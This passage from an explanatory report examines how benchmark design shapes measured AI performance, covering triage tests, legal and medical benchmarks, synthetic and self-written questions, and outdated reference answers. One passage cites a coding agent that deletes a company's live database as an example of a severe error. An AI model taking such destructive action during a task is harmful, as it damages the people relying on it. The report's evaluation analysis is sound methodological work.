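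A rigid format can also make models look worse. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested five recent models on how urgently patients needed care. The models were right 63.6% of the time when the prompt imposed constraints, such as choosing a single letter without asking questions first, and 70.1% of the time when the prompt was phrased more naturally.

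The Oxford trial isolates the user's effect fairly well because it used the same scenarios and models with and without people. Changing the format or choosing better cases would not have helped the participants much if they still left out symptoms and ignored correct suggestions. Addressing those problems requires a different product, or at least tests with real users.

The software around a model may also affect its performance. Researchers usually send benchmark questions through an API, a direct connection for programs, whereas most people use a chatbot with its own hidden instructions and settings. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) warns against assuming that the two give the same results.

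The effect of question choice is the hardest to isolate. Alaa and colleagues came closest by keeping the question and options and changing only the case. They attribute the drop in accuracy to the absence of answer options in real clinical work, but according to their appendix the models did see the options, so this can't be the reason. The remaining possible explanations are the messier notes, the imperfect matching and, for GPT-4, the missing answers.

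Their design also keeps the exam's mix of topics, because every question gets about ten notes no matter how common the condition is. It can therefore show the effect of items being unlike real cases, but not the effect of a benchmark having too many questions on one topic and too few on another. The Oxford team matched exam questions to scenarios by condition, so their comparison has the same limit. Measuring the full effect of selection bias would require sampling real cases in their actual proportions.

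### Law, finance and software

Direct comparisons of this kind are scarce outside medicine, and the most relevant evidence comes from software. *Design and Report Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which code changes passed a benchmark's tests but did not meet developers' expectations. Tests check whether the program behaves correctly, but developers may also care whether their colleagues can maintain the code.

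Law and finance firms may have privately tested whether benchmark scores predict performance on their own work. They have closed files with known outcomes, so a law firm could give several models the same 50 past assignments, have partners grade the results without knowing which model produced them, and compare the resulting ranking with the models' ranking on a public legal benchmark. The firm could publish the correlation between the two rankings without releasing confidential client files.

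### Can an unrepresentative test still rank models well?

There is a good argument that the choice of questions matters less than it seems. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, even when the subjects have little in common. If a general ability explains most of the differences between models, almost any demanding test will rank them roughly correctly, even for work that nobody has tested.

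The research group Epoch AI relies on the correlation between benchmarks for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks into one score per model. Epoch AI's *benchmark scores are well correlated* compares model rankings on 15 benchmarks and finds a median correlation of 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. If performance depended mainly on subject matter, the second figure should be much lower. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, likewise found positive correlations for all 28 pairs among eight benchmarks.

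*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that scores on some benchmarks predict scores on others. Zeng and Papailiopoulos collected 2,604 published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks and found that two numbers per model accounted for over 90% of the variation on the benchmarks the models shared. Their program, BenchPress, uses this structure to predict missing scores. Given a model's scores on five benchmarks, it predicted the model's other scores with a median error of 3.93 points. The researchers chose those five benchmarks using the same data, which makes the error look smaller than it should. In a stricter test, the program was trained only on models released before the one it had to predict and was given five randomly chosen scores. The median error was then 4.83 points.

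Also hiding every other benchmark in the target's category did not make prediction noticeably worse. It seems you can estimate a model's coding score about as well without any other coding tests. Someone who wants a rough ranking of models for legal work might reasonably conclude that a general index is enough.

The argument is weakest where it infers performance in real work from scores on other benchmarks. Benchmark developers select tasks in similar ways, such as by favoring those that are easy to check, so benchmark scores could agree closely even if all the benchmarks omit the same part of real work. The NOHARM correlations of 0.61 and 0.64 test the argument more directly and support it only partly.

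The reason the scores correlate also matters. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability makes a model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Scores would look much the same in either world, but in the contingent world they would poorly predict performance on work that developers have neglected, which is likely to include work that no benchmark tests. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* still treated the matter as open in August 2026.

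### Where the ranking argument fails

Rankings are least dependable when comparing a few recent models, which is the choice most buyers face. Epoch AI points out that a model from 2025 will beat one from 2019 at almost anything, so including both raises the correlation between any two benchmarks. It also notes that benchmarks may rank some models differently when all the models were released around the same time.

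BenchPress is much less accurate at ranking two models when their scores are close. It put 92.1% of pairs in the right order when their true scores were at least five points apart, and 83.8% of all pairs. Given the number of pairs in each group, this implies an accuracy of only about 56% for pairs less than five points apart, which is barely better than chance. This estimate is rough because the published figures are medians across benchmarks. If scores on one real benchmark can't reliably rank two close models on another, they probably can't reliably rank them on a law firm's work either.

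Rankings also can't support an absolute claim such as "safe to deploy". The best models in the first version of the NOHARM study still made about 12 to 15 severely harmful errors over 100 cases, most often by failing to recommend something important. The best model also scored 9.7 points higher on safety than generalist physicians working without AI. A hospital couldn't have learned either fact from a first place on MedQA, and it might find them reassuring or alarming depending on how it plans to use the model.

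An average score also counts all errors equally, though some do much more harm than others. *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (2026) contrasts a coding agent that misspells a command with one that deletes a company's live database. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* explains that sending a healthy person to a doctor mostly wastes time and money, while telling a seriously ill person to wait can be fatal. Two systems with the same accuracy could differ greatly in how often they tell seriously ill people to wait.

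A third problem is that a general score can hide a model's specialised strengths and weaknesses. In *KlinikeBench*, where models treat a virtual patient, GPT-5.3-Codex diagnosed 84.4% of cases correctly but completed the required tool steps, such as ordering examinations, in only 8.7%. Gemini 3.8 Flash led on those steps and GPT-5.6 Sol on asking the necessary questions, so the best choice depends on which part of the job the model is needed for. Epoch AI warns that its index may give a low score to a highly specialised model that is very capable in its own field, and Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that BenchPress cannot reliably predict scores for a model whose pattern of scores resembles no other's. A model trained only for tax law could well have such a pattern.

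The correlations justify using a general index to make a first shortlist, even in a field with few benchmarks of its own. Making the final choice between similar models, or deciding whether to use one at all, requires testing them on cases from the work in question.

### Claiming only what was tested

In a May 2026 paper, Hua and colleagues propose that benchmark makers use three steps to work out the "supported claim", the strongest statement that a score can justify.

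The benchmark's makers start by naming the work activity, such as inspection, advising or record-keeping. An occupation is too broad because it includes many activities, and a component such as retrieving documents is too narrow. They then describe which materials and tools the model had, what role it played, and at what stage of the work it came in. If the benchmark supplies the relevant documents, for instance, a high score is little evidence that the model could have found them. Finally, they state what was graded. A correct final figure is weaker evidence of an analyst's ability than a memo with sources and calculations that a colleague can check.

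In one software task from the benchmark APEX-SWE, a model writes a script that uploads a file to a particular storage location. Tests confirm that the script runs and the file arrives. The score is evidence of how well the model completes a specified integration task, but not of how well it would run production software, which also involves controlling access, monitoring the system and reversing changes that go wrong.

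The proposal makes overclaiming easier to spot with almost no extra effort, but it doesn't make a benchmark more representative. Hua and colleagues explicitly don't address how tasks are sampled, so a benchmark maker could follow all three steps and still choose unusually easy inspections. A report would also need to state where the tasks came from and what share of real work they represent. The proposal also doesn't replace evidence from actual use, which Hua and colleagues consider necessary for claims about productivity or safety in a particular workplace.

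In one of GDPval's public tasks, a model takes the role of a federal grants manager and creates a tool for assessing the risk posed by applicants. Experts then compare the tool with a professional's version. Hua and colleagues classify the task as mainly inspection and design. They conclude that the score is evidence of how well a model produces a specified compliance document from a fixed prompt, but not of how well it manages grants, because nobody used the tool to review an application, approve it or keep a record that an auditor could follow. They say GDPval is fairly open about such simplifications. But its public set has only five tasks per occupation, so a single task can move an occupation's score by 20 points.

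## How can questions be added without adding new bias?

Benchmark makers who want more questions can most easily get them from the source they already use. In the earlier clinic example, 70% of the 1,000 questions concerned diagnosis, compared with 30% of the clinic's work, and Model A scored 82% instead of the 68% it would get in the clinic. Suppose the makers add 500 exam questions, all on diagnosis. Diagnosis then makes up 80% of the benchmark, Model A's score rises to 84.7%, and the bias grows from 14 points to 16.7. The standard error shrinks from 1.2 points to 0.9, so the benchmark looks more reliable even though its score is further from Model A's accuracy in the clinic.

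Correcting the proportions only by adding items would take many new ones. For 700 diagnosis items to make up 30% of the total, the benchmark would need about 2,333 items, so the makers would have to add 500 on treatment and 833 on paperwork. Most teams would add fewer items and reweight.

New items can also repeat a flaw in the existing ones that reweighting cannot fix. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the tasks in GDPval and two similar benchmarks are well defined and relatively self-contained, so high scores would not show that a model could do a whole job. Adding more tasks in the same format would not remove this limitation.

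### Adding only what is missing

In August 2025, Chen and colleagues proposed a procedure called Comp-Comp, which they used to build the university benchmark PolyBench. The name stands for comprehensiveness (reaching every part of the field) and compactness (avoiding repetition). It has five steps:

1. A program collects documents about the field and maps them with embeddings.
2. It considers the documents in batches. For each batch, it estimates how crowded every part of the map is, first with the batch and then with the documents already accepted, and calculates the correlation between the two. A high correlation means that the batch mostly repeats existing topics. The program accepts the batch only if the correlation is below a threshold, which was 0.05 for PolyBench.
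3. It stops when no remaining batch qualifies and no gaps are left.
4. It generates a first set of questions from all the accepted documents.
5. It compares the documents with the questions to find gaps, generates more questions there, and repeats the search. Frequently asked questions and forum questions count as gaps wherever they fall on the map.

Comp-Comp prevents repetition by rejecting documents, and it has no step for removing a document or question later. If an existing benchmark has too many questions on one topic, applying Comp-Comp will leave them all in place. The order of the batches also matters, because the first batch on a topic can keep out a better one later.

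For PolyBench, a program filled in templates from the university's staff and course records to produce questions such as which professors in a department graduated from a particular school. Llama 3 8B, a small open model, wrote other questions from departmental documents. The templates produced 19,496 of the 24,883 questions (78%), probably because a database can supply an almost unlimited number of names to fill them. The procedure was meant to balance the benchmark, but most of the questions came from the material that was easiest to turn into questions.

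Chen and colleagues report that Comp-Comp needs only 1.7% of the potential questions. In one place they apply this figure to PolyBench as a whole, but in their experiments it refers to a reduced version with 424 of 24,591 questions. The five models they tested ranked in the same order on the reduced version, and their scores fell by 13.5% on average. Chen and colleagues conclude that the full set had inflated the scores. But most of the average drop comes from two old Vicuna models that scored below 0.1 out of 1 on the full set. The other three models' scores changed by about 0.02 or less.

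They also tried the method on MedQA, where one setting cut the test from 1,273 questions to 28 and raised a Llama model's accuracy from 68.4% to 78.6%. They count this as an improvement, but with 28 questions the standard error is about 9 points, so the rise could easily be chance. A higher score also isn't a sign of a better test.

New questions can also add bias through their grading. PolyBench grades open-ended answers by how much of their wording matches the reference answer. When Llama 3 8B could look up university documents, this score rose from 0.19 to 0.35, but experts' rating of how helpful its answers were fell from 3.7 to 3.1 out of 5.

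Chen and colleagues recommend Comp-Comp mainly for closed fields, where the relevant knowledge changes slowly and someone can collect nearly all of it. A university's course catalogue fits that description much better than medicine does.

### Where should the missing questions come from?

Commissioning questions from experts gives benchmark makers the most control, because they can ask for 40 questions in a category that has too few. They could also ask each expert for their most recent case in that category, which should reduce the tendency to choose memorable ones. *The AI Productivity Index* (2025) describes how Mercor's test of bankers', consultants', lawyers' and doctors' work grew from 50 to 100 cases per job. This made the scores more precise but left the balance between the four jobs unchanged. The grading method changed at the same time, so a difference between a model's old and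 new scores could come from either change. Regrading the old cases with the new method would separate the two effects.

Sampling from real work is the best way to get the right mix of questions, provided the sampling is close to random. HealthBench Professional uses real conversations between clinicians and ChatGPT, but their mix differs from that of ordinary use. Mercor's *Benchmarking methodology* notes that OpenAI selected examples that were hard for its own models and that about a third are deliberate attempts to make the model fail.

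Consent and anonymisation can skew a sample too. People may be less willing to share work that went badly, so it helps to ask for consent before anyone knows the outcome. Anonymisation is hardest for unusual cases, since a patient with a rare disease in a small town may be recognisable from the diagnosis and age alone. Dropping every such patient would remove many of the rare cases. A team could instead change details that don't affect the answer, and record how many cases it still had to drop from each stratum.

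#### Questions from a field's documents

If confidentiality rules out real cases, a program can generate questions from published documents, as in the graph of the childhood illness guideline. *From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks* (Sharma, Wolfers and Yıldız, 2025) describes a method that works with ordinary text and doesn't need a language model to write the questions.

Their program extracts about 300 key phrases from the abstracts of a field's research papers, merges those with nearly the same meaning, and finds sentences about each phrase in the full papers. It then lists words that are common in those sentences but don't appear with most of the other phrases. To create a prompt, it cuts a sentence off just before one of these words, and the model has to predict what comes next. The program creates 50 prompts for each phrase. One sentence about reinforcement learning, for example, stops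 after "Experience", and the missing word is "Replay", which completes the name of a training technique. The score depends on how high the correct word ranks among all the words the model could have produced.

To check the method, Sharma and colleagues took 281 similar prompts by hand from a textbook on deep learning. Across six models, results on the two tests had a correlation of 0.99. Even with so few models, the 95% interval runs from about 0.91 to just under 1. But the models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and the comparison covers only artificial intelligence, where the team developed the method. Both tests also consist of unfinished sentences, so their agreement doesn't show that either predicts how well a model does a researcher's work.

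For physics, biology and economics, the team compared its results with a benchmark that Claude had written from the program's own key phrases. If the program had missed a topic, Claude's benchmark would probably have missed it too.

The method can produce a new test from new papers at any time, which would limit contamination. But the experiments used RedPajama, a public collection of text assembled for training language models, so some of the models may already have been trained on the sentences.

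#### Questions from job descriptions

Benchmark makers can also start from a list of tasks and have a model invent the materials. *Self-building benchmarks* (del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler, 2025), written for the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, applied this method to 2,058 core O*NET tasks in business and finance, management, and computing. It kept only tasks that a model could do remotely with text and data and no other tools, which left 149 (about 7%). Computing, which dominates most agent benchmarks, kept the smallest share of its tasks, at 3.9%.

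For each task, a language model wrote the instructions, made up the data, and produced an answer key and a scoring program. The key had to score at least 99% when the program graded it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced valid exams for 123 of the 149 tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro for 116 and OpenAI's o3 for only 24. The team had developed the process using Claude, which probably helped Claude. The 99% requirement can catch an answer key that contradicts the scoring program, but not a mistake that appears in both.

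An exam can also be much narrower than the task it is named after. One of the 149 tasks is to monitor and evaluate finance staff, including decisions on promotions and dismissals, and models averaged 79.9% on its exam. An automatically graded text exam can't include observing someone's work for a year, so it should count as covering only a small part of that task.

### Checking generated questions

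Del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler recommend that human experts examine a random sample of the exams. If experts check 100 random items and find no faults, the makers can be 95% confident that fewer than 3% of all the items are faulty. With 20 items, the limit is about 14%. The experts should answer each item before they see the answer key, because a plausible answer is easy to accept. They should also say whether they have seen such a case at work.

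Checks of generated data often focus on whether the answers are right. For *A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring* (2026), three people rated how well the candidate suited the project in 80 pairings. A model's ratings agreed with theirs slightly more than the three people agreed with one another (0.79 against 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement). This is good evidence for the model's ratings, but it doesn't show that the invented projects resemble those that employers advertise.

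Experts can also approve generated questions without noticing that they differ in difficulty from human-written ones. *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* (2025) found that people often rated generated items as more valid than human-written ones, even though they were easier for models. *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (2025) found that generated questions tended to be more specific and technical, while real users' questions were often general or even vague. A model that does well on the generated questions may still have trouble identifying what a real user wants.

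Benchmark makers need to compare generated items with real ones from the same stratum by running several models on both. Even 50 real items would reveal a large difference in difficulty. The result can depend heavily on which model wrote the questions. In *Grounding Synthetic Data Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora* (2025), the ranking of models on questions written by Llama 4 Maverick had a correlation of 0.92 with their ranking on human-written questions. For questions written by GPT-4.1 mini, the correlation was 0.74, and the models also looked more capable than they were.

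#### Does the test favor the model that wrote it?

Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each write texts for a translation test and grade all three models' translations. Averaged over four languages, each model ranked itself first. A model's average rank improved by 0.09 to 0.24 places out of three on texts it had written when an independent program did the grading, and by 0.26 to 0.55 places when the model also did the grading. The languages included Bemba and Aymara, in which the models' writing is repetitive and distinctive, so the effect may be smaller for a medical benchmark in English.

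*Silencer* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that seven models did better on benchmarks they had written themselves, by about 10% of the average score in mathematics and 6% in language understanding. Wrong reference answers accounted for roughly 67% of this advantage in mathematics and 80% in language understanding, because a model that repeats its own mistake gets credit for it. The choice of topics accounted for 18% and 11%, and writing style for the rest. These shares are approximate, since the separate effects add up to more than the total.

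Yuan and colleagues reduced the bias by having several models pool their topics, reword one another's questions and compare answers before settling on an answer key. They also gave more weight to benchmarks that agreed with the combined result. The average correlation with human-made benchmarks rose from 0.655 to 0.833. Pooling can't correct a mistake that all the models share, such as an outdated drug dose, so someone who knows the field still has to check the answer keys.

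The Brookings paper includes a simple version of this test for the 13 tasks on which all three models produced valid exams.

| Exams written by | Claude's score | o3's score | Gemini's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53.8 | 55.6 | 43.4 |
| o3 | 26.2 | 43.4 | 20.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.5 | 67.5 | 63.2 |

All three models scored highest on Gemini's exams, which were evidently easier, so comparing one model's scores across exams would be misleading. A fairer method adjusts for both the difficulty of the exams and the ability of the model. The average on o3's exams is 30.1, o3's average on all exams is 55.5, and the overall average is 49.6. Without favoritism, o3 should score about 30.1 + 55.5 − 49.6 = 36.0 on its own exams. It scored 43.4, an advantage of 7.4 points. The same calculation gives 2.6 points for Gemini and 1.6 for Claude. Thirteen tasks are too few to be sure of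 these figures, but del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler's conclusion that self-preference exists but is not the main influence on scores seems reasonable. A fuller test would include other models from each family, since they may share the mistakes of the model that wrote the exam.

### Dividing 200 new questions

Even good questions can distort a benchmark if they are added to the wrong categories. Suppose a law firm has a benchmark of 300 questions and can afford 200 more. Half of the existing questions are on litigation because the makers used court decisions. The table shows two ways to divide the new questions.

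| Stratum | Share of work | Existing items | Missing from a 500-item benchmark | Added by need (new total) | Added with a minimum of 50 (new total) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts | 36% | 90 | 90 | 72 (162) | 32 (122) |
| Regulatory advice | 24% | 40 | 80 | 64 (104) | 35 (75) |
| Litigation | 20% | 150 | 0 | 0 (150) | 0 (150) |
| Employment | 12% | 15 | 45 | 36 (51) | 38 (53) |
| Property | 6% | 5 | 25 | 20 (25) | 45 (50) |
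| Immigration | 2% | 0 | 10 | 8 (8) | 50 (50) |

Contracts should make up 36% of the 500 items, or 180. There are already 90 contract items, so 90 are missing. All the strata together are 250 items short. A budget of 200 new items covers 80% of that shortfall, so each stratum gets 80% of the items it lacks.

This addition brings the benchmark much closer to the firm's work. It reduces the share of weight in the wrong strata from 30% to 10%, all of which is excess weight on litigation. But eight immigration items are too few for a separate score, because the standard error would be 14 points for a model with a true accuracy of 80%.

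The division in the last column first brings every stratum up to 50 items, which takes 140 of the 200, and then divides the other 60 according to the remaining need. The standard error for immigration falls to 5.7 points. But 22% of the weight is in the wrong strata, and immigration makes up 10% of the items but only 2% of the work, so the firm has to reweight the items before averaging. The reweighted average has an effective sample size of about 408, compared with 477 for the first division, so its standard error is about 2.0 points instead of 1.8.

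That is a small drawback if the firm wants to know whether it can trust a model with immigration cases. If it only wants to choose one model for all its work, the first division is better. The first division is also safer if the firm expects people to quote the plain average, since many readers will never see the weights.

### Higher and lower scores on Mercor's new tasks

GDPval shows how hard it can be to interpret an extension after someone has built it. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, a collection of leaderboards, includes GDPval Extended, for which Mercor's experts wrote 132 new tasks. In November 2026, these were the top five models on the new tasks:

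| Model | 213 public tasks | 132 new tasks | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 85.9% | 76.4% | 9.5 points |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 88.3% | 75.8% | 12.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 86.5% | 70.9% | 15.6 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 87.0% | 70.0% | 17.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 86.6% | 68.7% | 17.9 |

Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest public score of the five models but the highest score on the new tasks. Some of this reordering may be chance, because the public scores are within 2.4 points of one another and the standard error for a single score could be about that large. In an earlier and larger reversal, on a leaderboard Mercor showed in September, Claude Fable 5 was 7 points behind Claude Opus 5 on the public tasks but 2.4 points ahead on the new ones.

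The models' scores could be lower on the new tasks for several reasons. The models may have seen the public tasks in training, which would raise their public scores by different amounts. The new tasks may also be harder, or include more of the kinds of work that models do badly. Either difference could also change the ranking, since the models have different strengths. The drop is a single number for each model, so it can't show how much each cause contributed.

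Another of Mercor's extensions shows that difficulty can shift a lot. On its 447 new questions for *Humanity's Last Exam*, Claude Opus 5's score rose from 52.0% to 61.0%, and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 44.9% to 70.7%. Contamination of the public questions would have made scores lower on the new ones, so the new questions must be easier for these models or have more accurate answer keys.

Mercor could separate the causes better by matching new tasks to public ones by occupation and type of work, and having professionals attempt both sets. It could also test a model trained before OpenAI released GDPval in autumn 2025. If that model scored 12 points lower on the new tasks than on the public ones, and a newer model scored 17 points lower, the 12 points would have to come from the tasks themselves, and contamination could explain the other 5. The estimate would still be rough, because harder tasks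 don't lower every model's score equally.

Mercor also has a commercial interest in a large drop on private tasks, because the drop makes its data look more valuable. Mercor's *Off-the-shelf data* advertises datasets that AI companies can license for training, including one called GDPVal. A model trained on that dataset might also do better on the extension, even if the two share no tasks, because Mercor's experts may have written both to similar instructions.

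## How do questions go out of date, and how can a benchmark be refreshed?

A benchmark can get worse even if its questions stay the same, because the field it covers keeps changing. In 2014, Thailand's Supreme Court ruled that a woman could not claim her dead sister's old-age payment from the Social Security Fund, because the law did not name siblings among the heirs. The 2015 version does. If a benchmark included this case without its date, the reference answer would still be "no", and a model that answered "yes" based on the current law would be marked wrong.

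Such a question is a *stale item*, meaning that its reference answer was right when written but no longer is. A benchmark can also go out of date because the mix of work changes, even if every answer is still right. Suppose insurers simplify their forms, and paperwork falls from 40% to 20% of the work at the clinic in the earlier example, leaving diagnosis and treatment at 40% each. Model B's lead over Model A then shrinks from 8.5 points to 3. Reweighting can correct for this if someone recounts the clinic's work, but it can't account for a new kind of work that has no items yet. Research on how quickly the mix changes in any profession is hard to find.

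Sometimes the documents behind the items change while the knowledge in them stays correct. A publisher may merge two guidelines, or a software company may move an instruction to another page. An item that requires a citation of the old page will then penalise a model that correctly cites the new one.

### How stale items build up

If a share r of the answers changes each year, the share of stale items after t years is 1 − (1 − r)ᵗ. At 5% a year, that is about 14% after three years and 40% after ten.

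Suppose a benchmark is three years old and nobody has corrected it. One model gives the current answer to 85% of its questions. On 80% of them, an older model gives the answer that was right three years ago.

| | Score on the benchmark | Accuracy by today's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Up-to-date model | 72.9% | 85% |
| Outdated model | 80% | 68.6% |

The outdated model scores 7 points higher on the benchmark but 16 points lower when graded against today's correct answers. The example assumes that each model is equally accurate on changed and unchanged questions, and that the old and new answers never both count as correct.

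Real changes are less regular than a steady 5% a year. On July 1, 2025, Vietnam cut its 63 provinces to 34 and abolished all 696 districts, which changed the correct answers to thousands of questions about addresses at once. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) presents a benchmark built around this one event.

### How many answers have changed?

*When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) examined five general-knowledge benchmarks released between 2017 and 2023. A language model picked out the time-sensitive questions, such as which country has the most people, and a search program looked up the current answers. By July 2025, between 24% and 64% of the reference answers to these questions were out of date. The outdated share of each whole benchmark is lower, because most benchmarks also contain questions whose answers don't change. The search program was wrong in about one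 in ten of the cases that people checked, so some answers counted as out of date may still be correct.

If every answer was right on release, these figures imply that about 4.5% to 15% of the time-sensitive answers changed each year. The range is wide even for general knowledge, so a single rate is unlikely to hold across a whole profession.

The largest audit is in law. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) compared the law cited in 156,650 decisions of four Thai courts with the law as it stood on September 1, 2026. In 50.7% of the decisions, at least one cited section had changed or no longer existed. The share was 67.1% for the Supreme Court, whose decisions go back to 1935, and 23.3% for a specialised appeal court whose decisions start in 2016.

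However, far fewer than half of the answers are likely to be wrong, because a decision counts even if only one section has changed, and many amendments don't affect the outcome. The team's earlier benchmark, NitiBench, suggests a slower rate. Its questions on the Civil and Commercial Code used the law of 2024, and two years later 2.3% of their citations were out of date.

The team also checked 53 legal benchmarks from 19 jurisdictions. In 44 of them, at least some reference answers cite statutes, but only 10 give a date for every item and only 9 record which version of a statute the answer relies on. None grades a model on whether it used the right version. Finding the outdated items in most of these benchmarks would require researching the legal history of each question.

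In medicine, questions within one benchmark can go out of date at very different rates. Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models*, had experts compare two parts of MedGUIDE, a 2025 benchmark based on American cancer guidelines, with the latest versions of those guidelines. They found that 92.2% of the questions on the most common type of liver cancer still matched, but only 43.8% of those on non-small-cell lung cancer did. The lung cancer guideline gets four to six new versions a year, compared with one to three for liver cancer.

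Checking old questions can miss guidance that is entirely new. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, compared dated versions of medical guidelines and extracted 1,709 changes to recommendations. Additions were the most common kind (541, or 32%). A new recommendation may leave every existing answer correct, but the benchmark has no question about it.

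### What the wrong version costs

Akarajaradwong and colleagues used 1,670 items from Thai court decisions to measure the effect of outdated or anachronistic law. They gave 13 models the facts of each case, its date and the sections the court had relied on, using either the text in force on the day of the decision or the current text. Three other language models graded the answers from 0 to 10 on the rubric that Thai bar examiners use.

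In another experiment, the models had to find the law themselves with a search tool. The team changed only whether the tool searched current law or the law in force at the time.

| Law cited in the case | Items | Points lost when given the current text | Points lost when searching current law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 487 | 0.01 | −0.02 |
| Amended | 759 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| Repealed | 424 | 0.79 | 0.47 |

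The losses were smaller with the search tool, partly because the models often failed to find the right sections in either collection, and some never searched.

Among the amended items, models lost 0.45 points on the 428 where an amendment had changed the rule that decided the case, and nothing on the 331 where only the wording had changed. The paper attributes this sorting to people in one passage and to a model in another, so it is unclear how much people checked it. A benchmark that checked only section numbers would barely have detected the problem, because the models still cited mostly the same sections.

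These losses are modest on a ten-point scale and hardly affected the ranking. Giving all 13 models the text in force instead of the current text swapped only one pair of neighbours. But every model had received the same wrong text, and a ranking is at greater risk when models have learned different versions of the rules.

The cancer study shows this risk more directly. Huang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on current guidelines, using four formats of training question. Its score on MedGUIDE's mostly outdated lung cancer questions fell from 32.7% to between 23.2% and 28.7%. On a newer set of lung cancer cases whose answers follow current standards, its score rose from 44.8% to between 53.2% and 58.4%. The two sets differ in more than age, because the newer cases test how far a cancer has spread, while MedGUIDE tests decisions about care. But the model also improved on MedGUIDE's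 liver cancer questions, most of which are still valid, so outdated answers are the most likely reason for the drop on lung cancer.

But stale items don't always penalise a strong model. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 85.1% on the same lung cancer questions. Even if it answered every still-valid question correctly, it must have matched the reference answer on at least 73% of the outdated ones. It may have answered from the older guideline, or the current treatment may not have been among the options and it may have picked the closest one.

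Jiang and colleagues counted how often models were marked wrong for giving a current answer. Depending on the benchmark, this happened on 17% to 24% of the time-sensitive questions for GPT-4o mini and 8% to 14% for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. All eight models in the study date from 2023 or 2024, so the exact figures are out of date, but a model that knows more current answers will still have more chances to lose points this way.

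### When only the sources move

Software documentation changes constantly, so it is a good test of whether a benchmark remains usable after its source material is reorganised. In *Still Fresh?*, Kuissi, Subrahmanyan and colleagues (2026) took 203 programmers' questions about LangChain, a toolkit for building applications with language models. They collected documents and code from ten related projects in October 2024 and again in October 2025. LangChain's own collection shrank by 67% over that year.

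A language model checked whether each collection supported the 640 key facts needed to answer the questions. In 2025, only one fact was no longer supported. Much of the information now came from other projects, and LangChain's share of the supporting documents had fallen from 51% to 25%. Scoring against the 2024 files would have marked many useful documents as irrelevant.

The team also identified the relevant documents again and then ranked 14 search models on both collections. Only 1 of the 91 pairs of models changed order on one measure, but 14 pairs did on another, which rewards finding documents for every key fact.

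This is reassuring about sources that have moved, but the right answers may also have changed. Because the key facts came from the original answers, the study shows only that the 2025 documents support the old advice. It can't show whether programmers should still follow that advice or whether they now ask about other things.

### Dating items and flagging changes

The simplest fix is to attach a date to each question. The question about the sister's inheritance has a correct answer again once it includes the date of the decision. For each cited section, NitiBench+ stores the date, the text in force at the time and the current text. Its search collection contains 394,943 dated texts, so a model can look up the law as it stood on any day.

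The date has to appear in the question as well as in the benchmark's records, because an undated question partly tests which year a model assumes. Phan and Nguyen found that at least 20 of 67 models knew about Vietnam's new provinces. But when asked about an old address without a date, 14 of those 20 gave only the new province at most 11% of the time. Adding a date raised this to as much as 100%.

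Phan and Nguyen also stored the old answer for most items whose answer had changed, so a grader can distinguish outdated answers from other errors. Questions about places that the reform didn't change serve as a comparison, since a model that does badly on those too has problems besides outdated knowledge.

An old question may not represent current work, even if it is correctly dated. Lawyers need old law for disputes about past events, but they need current law to help a client plan a will. A benchmark of historical cases could have correct answers throughout and still contain too few questions about current law.

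Storing the source also lets a program compare the saved text with the latest version each month and send any differences to an expert. The size of a difference is a poor guide to its importance. In one Thai bankruptcy case, an amendment replaced "the two preceding sections" with "Section 115", which removed the protection the case depended on. A program that flagged only large edits could have missed it. Comparing statutes also won't reveal a new court ruling that interprets the same words differently.

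Items without a source that a program can monitor can still have a review date. Piryani, Mert and Jatowt (2026), in *How often do Answers Change?*, used a language model to sort 4,031 general questions into 12 classes by how soon the answer will probably change, from within an hour to never. A benchmark maker could use similar classes to check tax thresholds every year and anatomy every ten years. People agreed with the model's classes 76% of the time, so a missed review date would be a reason to check an item rather than delete it.

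Deleting outdated questions without replacing them creates selection bias, because questions on fast-changing subjects disappear first. If a benchmark starts with 100 questions on liver cancer and 100 on lung cancer, and they go out of date at the same rates as MedGUIDE's, removing the outdated ones leaves 92 and 44. Lung cancer then falls from 50% of the benchmark to 32%. NitiBench similarly limited its tax law questions to rulings from after 2021 that matched the current code, which kept the answers correct but left only 50 questions.

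### Regenerating questions from a revised guideline

If a program generates the questions from a structured version of a guideline, an expert can update that version and run the program again. Lundin and colleagues propose this for their graph of the childhood illness handbook. Rerunning the program would replace every affected question at once, including any that an item-by-item review might miss, and add questions about new recommendations.

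They also point out that regeneration can help with a kind of contamination that rewording can't fix, where a model has memorised the guideline behind a question it has never seen. If the guideline changes after the model's training, new questions can show whether the model uses the revised rule when given it or still gives the old one.

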